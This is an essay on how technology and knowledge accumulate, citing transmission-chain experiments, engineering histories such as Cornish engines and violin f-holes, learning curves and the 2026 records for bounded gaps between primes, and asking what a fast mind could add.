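The researchers ran 14 chains of five French students. Each student had five tries, saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds, and earned more if the next student did well. Average speed on the final try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, so the wheel took about 25 seconds to cover the metre instead of 29. The best possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap in four handovers.

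After the tries, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in moment of inertia and five in centre of mass. Students in the first generation got 4.6 right on average and those in the last got 4.5, where guessing would give 3.3. The students' understanding had not improved, even though the wheels had improved a good deal.

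The students' intuitions still guided their search. They mostly kept the centre of mass either at the hub or in the quarter of the wheel where it helped, and Derex and his co-authors accept that this sped up the improvement. But they found that the wheels could get faster without the students coming to understand them better.

In another 14 chains, students also wrote a theory of up to 340 characters for the next person. The wheels improved at about the same rate as in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both factors. Another 15 received one about inertia only, 17 received one about the centre of mass only, and 18 got nothing useful. Students who inherited a theory about only one factor mostly built wheels that fitted it, and they came to understand that factor better, and the other factor worse, than students without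 a theory did.

### The dispute over causal understanding

In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment in Lyon and found that understanding rose along with speed. They think people improve tools partly through technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave.

The Lyon team objected mainly to the test. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their informal account, the original questions included a "no difference" option that was never correct. Students who expected each option to be right equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time. The team wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option and added a control group who never used the wheel. People who had worked with the wheel understood it better than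 the control group.

The objection is reasonable but explains only part of the disagreement. A useless option lowers scores in every generation, so it could not have hidden a large improvement. But it could have shrunk a real improvement by about a third, which might make a small one undetectable in 14 chains.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. The wheels again got faster. This time the researchers also marked each participant's written theory from 0 to 4, and the theories got better over the first four generations. People with better theories tended to build faster wheels, but scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to either speed or theory. The researchers conclude that the test was flawed, because participants practised building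 wheels but then had to compare wheels that someone else had designed.

However, the theories may not measure understanding well either. Each participant read the previous person's theory before writing a new one, so participants could copy a good sentence without understanding the wheel any better. Someone who had seen several fast wheels could also describe what they had in common without knowing why they were fast.

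Osiurak's group then gave participants only partial or degraded information about earlier attempts (*Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*). Performance and understanding again rose together, and the solutions became more alike. The group takes this as a sign that people reconstruct good designs by reasoning. But solutions would also become more alike if there were only a few good designs and people kept whatever worked.

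In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes thinks that both sides need clearer terms. Osiurak's side has not settled whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning about physical things. The other side treats copying as behaviour that matches someone else's and says little about what happens in the copier's mind.

The results are consistent if keeping the better wheels is enough to make wheels faster, and people usually also learn something about wheels. For a fast mind, it matters a great deal whether the improvement comes from keeping the better wheels or from learning about them. Rolling all 20,736 wheels at about 25 seconds each would take six days, however fast the experimenter thought. Someone with a good knowledge of mechanics could calculate a nearly optimal wheel before rolling any of them.

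### More people to learn from

Henrich's equation implies that larger groups should keep difficult skills more easily. Yong (2013), in *Bigger groups mean complex cultures*, reported on two experiments that supported this. In the one from Derex's laboratory, 366 male students played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net. The net was harder to make but earned more. Everyone then worked alone, but after each attempt they could see the others' scores and watch how one of them had made a design.

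The table shows how many groups had nobody making nets by the end. The last column gives the number expected if members did not influence one another and each had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads, the estimate in Derex and colleagues (2014), *Derex et al. reply*.

| Group size | Number of groups | Groups with no net-maker | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
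| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

For example, if each person has an 80% chance of ending up making arrowheads, two independent people would both do so with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, or in an expected 9.6 of 15 pairs. The probability that 16 independent people would all do so is about 3%.

Derex and colleagues were replying to *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014), in which Andersson and Read reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. The close match in the table counts against that conclusion and shows that larger groups kept the net mostly because they had more people who might keep it. Individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Derex and colleagues think group size should help mainly through sheer numbers. A fast mind could get much of the same benefit by making many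 independent attempts.

*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) describes the other experiment, by Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014). Newcomers in some chains had one model, a person from the previous generation to learn from, while newcomers in others had five. One task was to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. After ten generations, the least skilled person with five models did better than the most skilled person with one. In the other task, the researchers trained the first generation to tie complicated knots, and later generations lost less of the skill with five models. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi (2014) likewise found that chains got better at a jigsaw puzzle with three models but not with one.

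Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result when 543 students made paper planes. Each generation consisted of one, two or four people, who studied every plane from the generation before. Over eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres with one person per generation and by 0.22 metres with two, but fell by 0.23 metres with four. The larger groups started with more varied planes and a better top plane, but they failed to build on them.

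The experiments differ mainly in how much choice people had. Derex's players chose one design to look at, and most of Muthukrishna's participants chose to copy the most successful person. Fay's students had to study all four planes in turn, for a minute and a half each, and then build their own after the experimenters took the planes away. The more planes they saw, the less closely they copied any of them. Fay and colleagues suspect that four planes were too much to hold in working memory, but say people may also have copied less accurately because they combined features of several planes.

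More models therefore seem to help when people can find the best one and ignore the rest. Fay and colleagues also analysed every plane, including the bad ones. This makes large groups look worse than they would in a society that needs only one good design and can recognise it.

### Groups, lone players and random search

Derex and Boyd compared groups with people working alone in a game that required a long series of discoveries. Players combined materials into tools and tools into better tools. For example, two refined stones made a stone tool, which could be combined with a bough and a string to make a handaxe. With the handaxe, players could cut down the trees they needed to build a totem pole. Further discoveries let them carve and paint the pole for more points.

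Sixty people played alone and sixty played in groups of six, where they could see one another's discoveries and how to make them. Of the lone players, 18% built a totem, compared with 87% of those in groups. Lone players scored 181 on average, and people in groups scored 1,461. The best lone player scored 1,250, and 70% of the people in groups scored at least that high.

The recipes mattered a great deal. Groups that could see one another's tools but not how to make them averaged 654, while groups of three with full recipes averaged 774. Nobody in either kind of group beat the best lone player.

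Derex and Boyd also had computer programs play by combining items at random. The programs scored 51 on average when playing alone and 99 in groups of six, where they could learn from one another. A person playing alone did nearly twice as well as a connected group of random searchers. People could guess what was worth trying. On their first move, the 60 lone players tried only 20 of the 209 possible combinations between them. This supports Osiurak's side more than the first wheel experiment does, although Derex and Boyd warn that the game invited common-sense guesses about stones and string. Guessing would probably help less with something whose workings are as hard to understand as a kayak's.

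Each lone player had as much time as each group member, so a group of six had six times as much playing time in total. A fast mind could also make six times as many attempts in the same period. The experiment can't show how much of the groups' lead came from extra attempts and how much from having different people. On average, five of the six members made at least one discovery that was new to their group, so the lead didn't come from everyone copying one brilliant player.

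### Keeping different approaches alive

In another version of the totem game, each of the six players could see only one other player at a time, and that player changed during the game. These partly connected groups averaged 1,275, which was not significantly different from the fully connected groups' 1,461. Every member of the partly connected groups built a totem, and 90% matched or beat the best lone player.

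Derex and Boyd (2016) then found a case where partial connection helped. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, participants mixed ingredients to make a remedy for a virus. They could improve the remedy along two separate lines, and the best remedies combined products from both. People in fully connected groups copied the line that was ahead early and abandoned the other. Partly connected groups kept more variety and found complex remedies that no fully connected group found.

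Lazer and Friedman's model predicts this effect, and the experiment found it in real people. But Derex and Boyd had designed the task so that the two lines would eventually combine. In a real field, the approach that currently looks worse may actually be worse, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will be needed.

Good methods can also disappear because few people discover them and they are hard to learn. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson and colleagues (2022) asked 3,450 people to sort items whose values they couldn't see, so they could learn the order only by comparing items. Participants passed their solutions on through 12 generations in 20 populations. A few people discovered efficient sorting algorithms that computer scientists already knew. These algorithms lasted when learners could choose whom to learn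 from, but otherwise they often disappeared, and people settled on worse methods that were easier to pass on.

According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, people can improve solutions without understanding why they work, as long as they selectively copy the successful ones. Thompson's populations still depended on a few people to discover the algorithms and on learners to understand an algorithm well enough to carry it out. Selective copying let one person's rare discovery benefit everyone who came later, which helps explain how individual ability and a large population can both be important.

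A machine, rather than a person, can make the rare discovery. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), Brinkmann and colleagues placed an algorithm among the people in some chains solving a planning problem. The person directly after the algorithm did better, but the gain soon vanished further down the chain. In *Experimental evidence for the propagation and preservation of machine discoveries in human populations* (2025), Brinkmann and colleagues found that people kept a machine's strategy when it was hard to discover, possible to learn and clearly better. A very fast mind might therefore find many solutions that people could use, but its human successors would probably drop those they found hard to follow.

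### A team against the best individual

Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006) came closest to testing a team against one able mind, in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*. Ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each trial, the solver proposed a sum in letters, such as A + D, and got the answer in letters. The solver then guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether the guess was right.

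A clever question can reveal much more than an obvious one. The digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so a solver who asks for the sum of all ten letters immediately learns which letters stand for 4 and 5. Groups of three, four and five asked more complex questions and needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. Pairs did about as well as the better of two people working alone.

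These groups did more than defer to their most able member. But the best of five students is not an exceptional thinker, and Laughlin and colleagues counted trials rather than minutes of thought. Three people discussing a question do more thinking per trial than one person does in the same time. A fast mind could also do more thinking before each question, so it might match the group unless the group's advantage came from its members' different approaches.

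Fay and colleagues also had 31 people each build eight planes in succession. These people improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as the 1.21 metres gained in chains where eight different people each built one plane.

Fay and colleagues advise caution about this comparison, because someone who builds eight planes gets more practice than people who build one each. But a fast mind would have the same advantage over a series of short-lived human researchers, so the comparison is fair for this purpose. However, the task was easy enough for one person to make progress alone. The totem game suggests that a task requiring a longer series of discoveries would favour a group, although nobody in that game played alone for six times as long.

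### Why the results may not carry over to research

The participants had minutes to learn something that an engineer would study for years. Most were students at one university, with similar schooling, so a group of them probably gained less from variety than a research team would. Högberg and colleagues also note that their participants worked through a screen, and that many were surprised to discover a real wheel in front of them. By contrast, a person learning to make and use a bow handles the materials from childhood.

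Some participants also had little reason to explain their work well. In Gothenburg, the last person in each chain knew that nobody would read their theory, and the quality of the theories dropped. Scientists who expect others to use and criticise their work have a stronger motive to explain it well.

The biggest difference from research is that the experimenters had already decided what counted as success and could measure it almost at once. A student learned within half a minute whether one wheel was faster than another, whereas a drug developer may wait years for a comparable answer and a mathematician may not know whether a half-finished approach will work. Fast, reliable scores make it easy to choose whom to copy, so the experiments probably overstate how well selective copying works elsewhere. They would also overstate a fast mind's advantage, because it would rarely have to wait for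 a result.

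## Case histories from engineering

Engineers have sometimes set up the kind of quick, public scoring that makes it easy to improve at laboratory tasks. In 1811, for example, mine managers in Cornwall, England, began publishing monthly figures on how efficiently each of their steam engines used coal.

### Cornish pumping engines

Deep mines in Cornwall flooded, and the coal for pumping them out had to come by sea from Wales. Engineers therefore rated an engine by its "duty", the pounds of water it raised one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 wasted fuel because it heated and cooled the same cylinder on every stroke. After varying the parts of a small model one at a time, John Smeaton built a Newcomen engine in 1772 with a duty of 9.45 million, almost double that of earlier ones (Nuvolari 2001, *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*).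 James Watt then added a separate condenser so that the cylinder could stay hot, which raised the duty to 18 million and later to 26 million.

Watt's patent was so broad that it blocked other engineers' improvements until it expired in 1800. Even then, progress did not resume. The mine owners were content to stop paying Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton a third of their fuel savings, and they neglected their engines for about a decade. Then a group of managers started *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly list of each engine's design, operation and duty. A counter in a locked box recorded each engine's strokes, so engineers could not easily exaggerate its performance.

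At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure steam engine and let anyone copy it. From 1821 to the early 1840s, the average duty rose from 28 million to over 50 million, and the duty of the best engines rose from 47 million to over 100 million. Engineers raised the steam pressure further, cut off the steam earlier in each stroke so that it did more work by expanding, enlarged the boilers and reduced heat loss. William Pole, who wrote a treatise on these engines in 1844, found it hard to say who had introduced which improvement.

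The engineers varied the designs, the managers selected among them by hiring engineers whose engines performed well, and the journal passed the results on to everyone. Owners had little reason for secrecy because many held shares in several mines. Nuvolari also suggests that the engineers avoided getting stuck in a local optimum because a few kept building compound engines, which use the same steam in more than one cylinder, while most copied Trevithick.

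The result was very good for its time but far from the best possible. A bushel of good coal releases roughly 900 million foot-pounds of heat, so Smeaton's engine turned about 1% of it into useful work, Watt's about 3% and the best Cornish engines about 11%. Modern coal power stations can exceed 40%.

Nuvolari attributes the faster progress to the sharing of information. There was little progress in the decade after the patent ended in 1800, which supports his view by showing that the end of the patent was not enough. But the journal and Trevithick's engine appeared almost together, so their effects are hard to separate.

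Faster thought would probably have helped. Cornish engineers had no adequate theory and could only extrapolate from existing engines. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out by reasoning that the most work an engine can get from heat depends on the temperatures between which it operates. A fast mind might have reached this conclusion decades earlier and told the engineers to aim for hotter steam. But they would still have needed boilers strong enough to hold it, and mines that needed new engines. Duty rose quickly while copper mining was expanding. It slowly declined in the recession after the 1850s, even though engineers could still read all the old reports.

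### The sound holes of the violin

Violin makers had no published ratings of their instruments and no theory of how they worked. Derex used the change from round sound holes to f-shaped ones as an example of improvement without understanding. *The evolution of air resonance power efficiency in the violin* (Nia, Jain and colleagues, 2015) explains why the new shape was louder. At the violin's lowest resonance, air flows mainly near the edge of a hole, so a long, narrow hole lets more air through than a round one of the same area.

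Between the fiddles of the tenth century and the classical violin, the perimeter of the sound holes tripled for a given area. This raised their conductance, a measure of how easily air flows through them, by about 50%. Sound power is roughly proportional to conductance^1.7, so it roughly doubled (1.5^1.7 ≈ 2).

Measurements of 470 violins by the Amati, Stradivari and Guarneri families of Cremona, Italy, show that the f-holes became about 30% longer from 1560 to 1745, which increased the violins' acoustic power by roughly 60%.

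To test whether copying errors could explain this, Nia and colleagues imagined a maker who copies the better of two recent violins. The maker can't cut wood exactly, so one violin will have slightly longer holes than the other. If the maker always copies that one, the average hole length will slowly increase. The gain per generation is the expected hole length of the best violin in the pool minus the average hole length.

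They assumed that a new generation of violins came every tenth of a year, or about five weeks. On this assumption, every change they measured before the nineteenth century was at least ten times slower than the change that choosing between two violins could have produced. A 70-millimetre hole that grew 30% longer over 185 years, or 1,850 generations, would have grown by about a hundredth of a millimetre per generation, which is finer than anyone could cut by hand.

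The calculation shows that copying errors were enough to explain the changes, but makers may still have planned some of them. Nia and colleagues acknowledge that small deliberate changes would look the same as errors. The result also depends on the five-week figure. If makers used the same template for several years, there were far fewer generations, and the faster changes might be too large to attribute to error.

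The scientists Savart and Chanot made drastic planned changes to the violin in 1817 and 1819. Their sound holes gave about 23% and 17% less power than the classical f-holes, and their designs did not catch on. Nia and colleagues conclude that making only small changes protected traditional makers from their own mistaken ideas. But two failures are weak evidence against planning in general, especially since neither man had a correct theory of the airflow.

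A modern researcher can calculate the airflow through a hole of any shape without building a violin. A fast mind that worked out the theory in the sixteenth century could have compared thousands of shapes on paper, which might have saved centuries. But the theory covers only the lowest resonance, so makers would still have had to build violins and listen to them to judge the rest of the sound. Nobody has shown that the f-hole is the best possible shape, even for loudness.

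### Propellers and landing gear

In 1916 aircraft designers needed to know how a propeller would perform before they built it, but nobody could calculate this reliably. William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford University decided to measure it. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, made their work a case study in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He calls their method parameter variation, which means systematically changing a device's features or working conditions and recording how it performs.

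Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first 48 models, which were three-foot pine propellers. They came in two blade outlines, two blade widths, two kinds of blade face and six versions of the pitch (how far a propeller would advance in one turn if the air did not give way). Durand and Lesley tested all 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 combinations, so they could see how the features affected one another. Smeaton changed one part at a time and could have missed these effects. But the number of models soon becomes unmanageable when every combination is tested, since ten two-way choices would require 1,024 propellers for each version of the pitch.

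Durand and Lesley saved a lot of work by using a ratio. The performance of a propeller of a given shape depends mainly on V/(ND), where V is the aircraft's speed, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter. In Durand's example, an 8-foot propeller turns 20 times a second on an aircraft flying at 72 miles per hour, or 105.6 feet per second, so the ratio is 105.6/(20 × 8) = 0.66. At that value, the model of the same shape converted 74% of the engine's power into useful work, so the full-size propeller should do about the same. Durand and Lesley later checked this kind of inference by flying five full-size propellers (*Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*).

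By 1926 Durand and Lesley had tested 125 propellers. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), aircraft engineers used the data for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes. Designers could choose the best of the shapes tested, but a very different shape might have been better.

Durand and Lesley also investigated how far theory could replace the tests. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, they treated a blade as a row of small wings, measured the lift and drag of each wing section in a wind tunnel, and added up the forces. In 300 calculations for normal working conditions, the predicted power was off by 7.6% on average and the predicted efficiency by 3.2 percentage points. They found no consistent pattern that would have allowed a simple correction, as 153 power figures were too low and 147 too high. They had left out several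 effects, such as the way a propeller speeds up the air before it reaches the blades, because no accepted theory gave their size.

A fast mind might have supplied that theory sooner. Hermann Glauert's 1926 textbook on wings and propellers explained how to estimate the incoming airflow, and he needed no new propellers to work it out. Better theory would have reduced the number of models worth testing, but each test would have taken just as long. Durand and Lesley ran the motor for 15 to 20 minutes before each one to warm up the bearings. The theory also required lift and drag figures from a wind tunnel.

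Vincenti's 1994 study of retractable landing gear describes a less orderly search. In the early 1930s some designers tried various ways of folding the wheels into the wings or fuselage. Others, notably Jack Northrop, left the wheels down and enclosed them in streamlined covers known as trousers. Retraction reduced air resistance but added weight, cost and parts that could fail. Vincenti argues that designers at the time could not know that retraction would win, even though Northrop's choice looks like a mistake today. He explains this using Campbell's theory of blind variation and selective retention.

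Retractable wheels eventually replaced trousers because aircraft became faster. The power needed to push wheels through the air rises with the cube of speed, so an aircraft that flies twice as fast needs eight times as much power for the same wheels. Trousers were sensible on the aircraft of 1930 but a poor solution for the faster ones of 1940. A fast mind could have calculated the speed at which retraction became worthwhile, provided it had wind-tunnel measurements and knew the weight of the mechanism. To predict when aircraft would reach that speed, it would also have had to foresee improvements in engines, fuels and airframes that other people had not yet made.

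### Learning curves

A few case histories can't show how regular improvement is. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The general form of this relationship is known as Wright's law:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b,

where a is the cost of the first unit and b measures how quickly costs fall. For a 20% fall per doubling, 2^−b must equal 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first aeroplane costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000, the eighth $51,200 and the thousandth about $10,800. Progress per aeroplane slows down sharply. The first 20% saving takes one extra aeroplane, while the saving after the 1,000th takes another 1,000.

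*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tested Wright's law and five rival formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. Nagy and colleagues used each formula to forecast costs from earlier data and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, but a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was almost as good. The two are hard to tell apart because output usually grew exponentially too. The test covers only technologies that people made for long enough to leave a record, which excludes many that failed.

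Costs can fall as cumulative output grows even if workers and engineers learn nothing by making things. Suppose that cumulative output doubles every two years while cheaper materials and university research cut costs by 10.6% a year. Costs then fall by 20% with each doubling, which fits Wright's law perfectly. Lower costs can also increase output, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

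The Second World War offers a better test, because governments ordered weapons whether or not prices were falling. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022), in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, used American wartime production to separate the effect of experience from that of time, and attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to each. Learning by doing therefore seems real, but a learning curve fitted to peacetime data may greatly exaggerate it.

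*Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney et al., 2011) explains why costs might follow such a curve. In its model, a technology consists of components, and changing one affects the cost of others. At each attempt, an engineer randomly redesigns one component and all those linked to it, and keeps the new versions only if their combined cost is lower.

Suppose that d components are linked in this way and that each currently costs c, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance that random new versions will be cheaper overall is roughly proportional to c^d, because all of them must come out cheap together. When an attempt succeeds, the saving is roughly proportional to c. The average saving per attempt is therefore proportional to c^(d+1), which means that after m attempts

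cost is proportional to m^(−1/d).

If the components are independent (d = 1), halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. If three are linked, it takes eight times as many, and if ten are linked, 1,024 times as many. If the number of attempts grows in step with output, Wright's 20% drop in cost with each doubling of output corresponds to about three linked components.

A fast mind that made 1,000 times as many attempts would cut the cost to a tenth when three components are linked, but only to about half when ten are. It could make that many attempts only if it could test each one by thinking or by computer, as it can with some software. If each attempt requires a production run, the speed of the factory limits the number of attempts. However, the model assumes an engineer who chooses changes at random and never learns why one failed. A mind that understood the links could avoid most of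 the bad attempts, or redesign the product so that fewer components affected one another.

### The QWERTY keyboard

A keyboard layout is valuable partly because other people use the same one. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that this can keep a poor design in use. Christopher Sholes and his associates developed the QWERTY layout around 1870, when a typewriter's metal arms jammed if neighbouring ones struck in quick succession. According to David, the layout reduced jamming. Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying QWERTY machines, and the layout remained the standard after improved typewriters had stopped jamming.

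In 1936, August Dvorak patented a rival layout that put the most common letters under the strongest fingers. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to it gained enough speed to recover the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study had compared its groups unfairly and that Dvorak, a naval officer with a financial interest in his layout, had probably been involved in it. In a more careful study for the US government in 1956, Earle Strong retrained ten typists on the Dvorak keyboard. They needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Strong then trained them further alongside a group of QWERTY typists, who improved more. Other research that Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed put the Dvorak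 keyboard's advantage at only a few per cent. They also pointed out that QWERTY had to compete with many other keyboards in the 1880s and 1890s.

Suppose Dvorak is 5% faster and switching takes 100 hours. A typist then needs about 2,000 hours to recover the time, which is a year of full-time typing but more than five years at an hour a day. Many people would be sensible to stay with QWERTY even if they agreed that Dvorak was better. Beginners have no old habit to unlearn, but they still benefit from knowing the layout on everyone else's keyboard.

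Liebowitz and Margolis are more convincing than David on how much QWERTY disadvantages its users. Their criticism doesn't refute David's mechanism, though, because people do choose a keyboard partly by what others use, and this can preserve an early choice whether or not it was the best. The case is therefore good evidence that early events can determine a standard, but poor evidence that the resulting loss is large. It also doesn't show that QWERTY is optimal, since Sholes compared very few of the roughly 4 × 10^26 ways to arrange 26 letters.

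A fast mind could compare many keyboard layouts using letter frequencies and measurements of finger speed. But it would have to wait for people to practise before it knew how well they typed on a new one, and then persuade millions to change.

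## Case histories from mathematics and physics

Mathematicians can pass on their work more completely than engineers, because a fully written proof contains everything a colleague needs to check it. They also rarely have to wait for a factory or a wind tunnel, so a fast mind should gain more in mathematics than almost anywhere else. Physicists depend on observations, some of which took decades to collect.

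### Bounded gaps between primes

Prime numbers become rarer as they get larger. The average gap between neighbouring primes near x is about ln x, which is 14 near a million and 230 near 10^100. Pairs that differ by only 2, such as 17 and 19, still appear among large primes. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many such pairs, and nobody has proved it. An easier problem is to find a fixed number B such that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by at most B.

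Mathematicians approach this with a list of shifts. The list 0, 2, 6 turns any number n into n, n + 2 and n + 6, so 11 gives 11, 13 and 17. If at least two of the three are prime for infinitely many n, then B can be 6. The list 0, 2, 4 is ruled out because one of the three numbers it produces is always a multiple of 3. A list is admissible if no prime always divides at least one of the numbers it produces.

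The next step is to take an average. Mathematicians give each n a weight, favouring values for which the listed numbers look likely to be prime, and calculate the weighted average number of primes on the list. If the average exceeds 1, some n must produce at least two primes. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım found weights for which, as Maynard (2019) explains in a survey, the average is close to

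4 × log R / log X,

where X is the size of the numbers and R limits how large the divisors used in the weights can be. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965, which describes how evenly primes spread over the possible remainders on division, allows any R just below X^(1/4). The average therefore comes out just below 4 × 1/4 = 1. Goldston and co-authors (2005), in *Small Gaps between Primes Exist*, pointed out that any improvement of the theorem would give bounded gaps.

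Yitang Zhang, then a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, made the improvement in 2013. His version of the theorem went slightly further, though only for divisors without large prime factors. With a list of 3.5 million primes, it gave a bound of 70 million. *New bounds on gaps between primes* (Sutherland, 2013) quotes Zhang's description of the method as "a refinement of the recent work of Goldston, Pintz and Yildirim".

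Zhang also built on theorems by Bombieri, Fouvry, Friedlander, Iwaniec and Deligne. He thought of restricting the divisors on 3 July 2012, but according to Pintz's *On the ratio of consecutive gaps between primes* (2014), a paper on such a "smoothed" sieve had been online since February 2006. Pintz co-wrote the earlier paper, so he had an interest in the point, but the dates are public. The idea had been available to everyone in the field for six years, and nobody had used it for this purpose.

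### From 70 million to 246

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, then organised Polymath8, an open collaboration in which people posted partial results online for anyone to build on. Zhang had used a block of consecutive primes as his list, and participants found narrower ones and checked them by computer. In *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), Tao recalls that ten minutes of effort could lower the bound and briefly earn someone the world record. Other participants strengthened Zhang's theorem, exceeding the 1965 limit by more than ten times Zhang's margin. The list shrank to 632 numbers and the bound to 4,680.

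Almost all of this was incremental problem solving, with a public score much like the Cornish engines' monthly duty figures. The survey *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014) suggests that without the project there might have been thousands of separate papers, each improving the bound in its own way.

In November 2013 James Maynard lowered the bound to 600 without using Zhang's theorem. Maynard (2013), in *Small gaps between primes*, changed the weights. Earlier weights depended on the divisors of the product of all the listed numbers, whereas his treated each number's divisors separately. This replaces the 4 in the formula with a quantity M_k, which keeps growing, roughly like ln k, as the length k of the list increases. The average is now M_k × 1/4, so the proof works once M_k exceeds 4. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, calculates that M_k is at least 3.94 for a list of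 50, 3.99 for 53 and 4.01 for 54.

Even a much weaker theorem would have been enough. If it allowed R to reach only X^(1/10), M_k would have to exceed 10, and a longer list would achieve that. The barrier that mathematicians had tried to break since 2005 came from their choice of weights.

Tao found the same method independently at about the same time. A second phase of Polymath8 then combined it with further ideas and heavy computation to reach a list of 50 numbers and a bound of 246. The resulting paper, *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes* (2014), also proves that sieve methods alone can't get below 6, and so can't reach 2, even if one assumes a strong unproved conjecture about primes.

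Maynard's step was the least incremental, but it too had a predecessor. Pintz says that it resembles Goldston and Yıldırım's first attempt, in which they found only gaps a quarter of the average size. The 2005 weights did much better at first but stopped just short of bounded gaps. The same thing happened to Ann and Ben on the three-digit landscape, where the design that scored worse led to the best solution. Maynard needed no theorem newer than 2005, so a fast mind could in principle have found his method eight years earlier.

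### The records of 2026

The bound stayed at 246 for 12 years. Polymath8 had found that theorems like Zhang's did more harm than good for pairs of primes, because they exclude divisors with large prime factors. Stadlmann (2026), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, kept the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem where it applies and added the newer theorems beyond its range, which required proving versions of them with looser restrictions. She lowered the bound to 240, the smallest possible improvement, since it shortens the list by one.

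Stadlmann thought the method could give a better result. Polymath8 had used polynomials of degree up to 27, while she needed only degree 21, and even those calculations could take days. She presented the result as a "proof of concept" because her time and resources were limited. According to Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026), she had worked on it for about two years and published quickly, partly because of reports that OpenAI was working on a similar problem.

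Her paper appeared on 31 August. On 3 September the company Axiom Math announced a bound of 212, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed almost immediately with 188 and 186. A day later, *Prime gaps at most 182* (Sharifi, 2026) presented a manuscript by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a bound of 182. The table converts the bounds into list lengths. For the results after Stadlmann's, it uses the longest admissible list that fits within the bound.

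| Result | Date | Length of list | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Polymath8, first phase | 2013 | 632 | 4,680 |
| Maynard | November 2013 | 105 | 600 |
| Polymath8, second phase | 2014 | 50 | 246 |
| Stadlmann | 31 August 2026 | 49 | 240 |
| Axiom Math | 3 September 2026 | 45 | 212 |
| Anthropic | 3 September 2026 | 41 | 188 |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 40 | 186 |
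| Sharifi, with GPT-6 Astra | 4 September 2026 | 39 | 182 |

Axiom Math built directly on Stadlmann's ideas. According to Chip.pl, mathematicians say that 212 is close to what she could have reached with more time and computing power. The company also had a head start because its AI system had already translated the proofs of the bounds 600 and 246 into Lean. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, by Chen, Hariharan and colleagues, describes that work.

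OpenAI's result did not come from her paper. Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, told Han Yangmei (韩扬眉, 2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that he gave the problem to an internal version of GPT-6 Astra on 15 August. The model lowered the bound from 246 to 240, then quickly to 188, and after a longer effort to 186. This timing fits a rumour that theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on in a post on the social network Mathstodon on 22 August, that an AI company had lowered the bound significantly.

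Su says that he supplied only simple prompts and that the new technical idea was beyond his own expertise. The weights involve two sets of divisors, which the proof has to combine. The model found conditions under which small prime factors in one set compensate for larger ones in the other, so that the combined divisors still split into pieces of the right sizes. This lets the weights cover a wider range.

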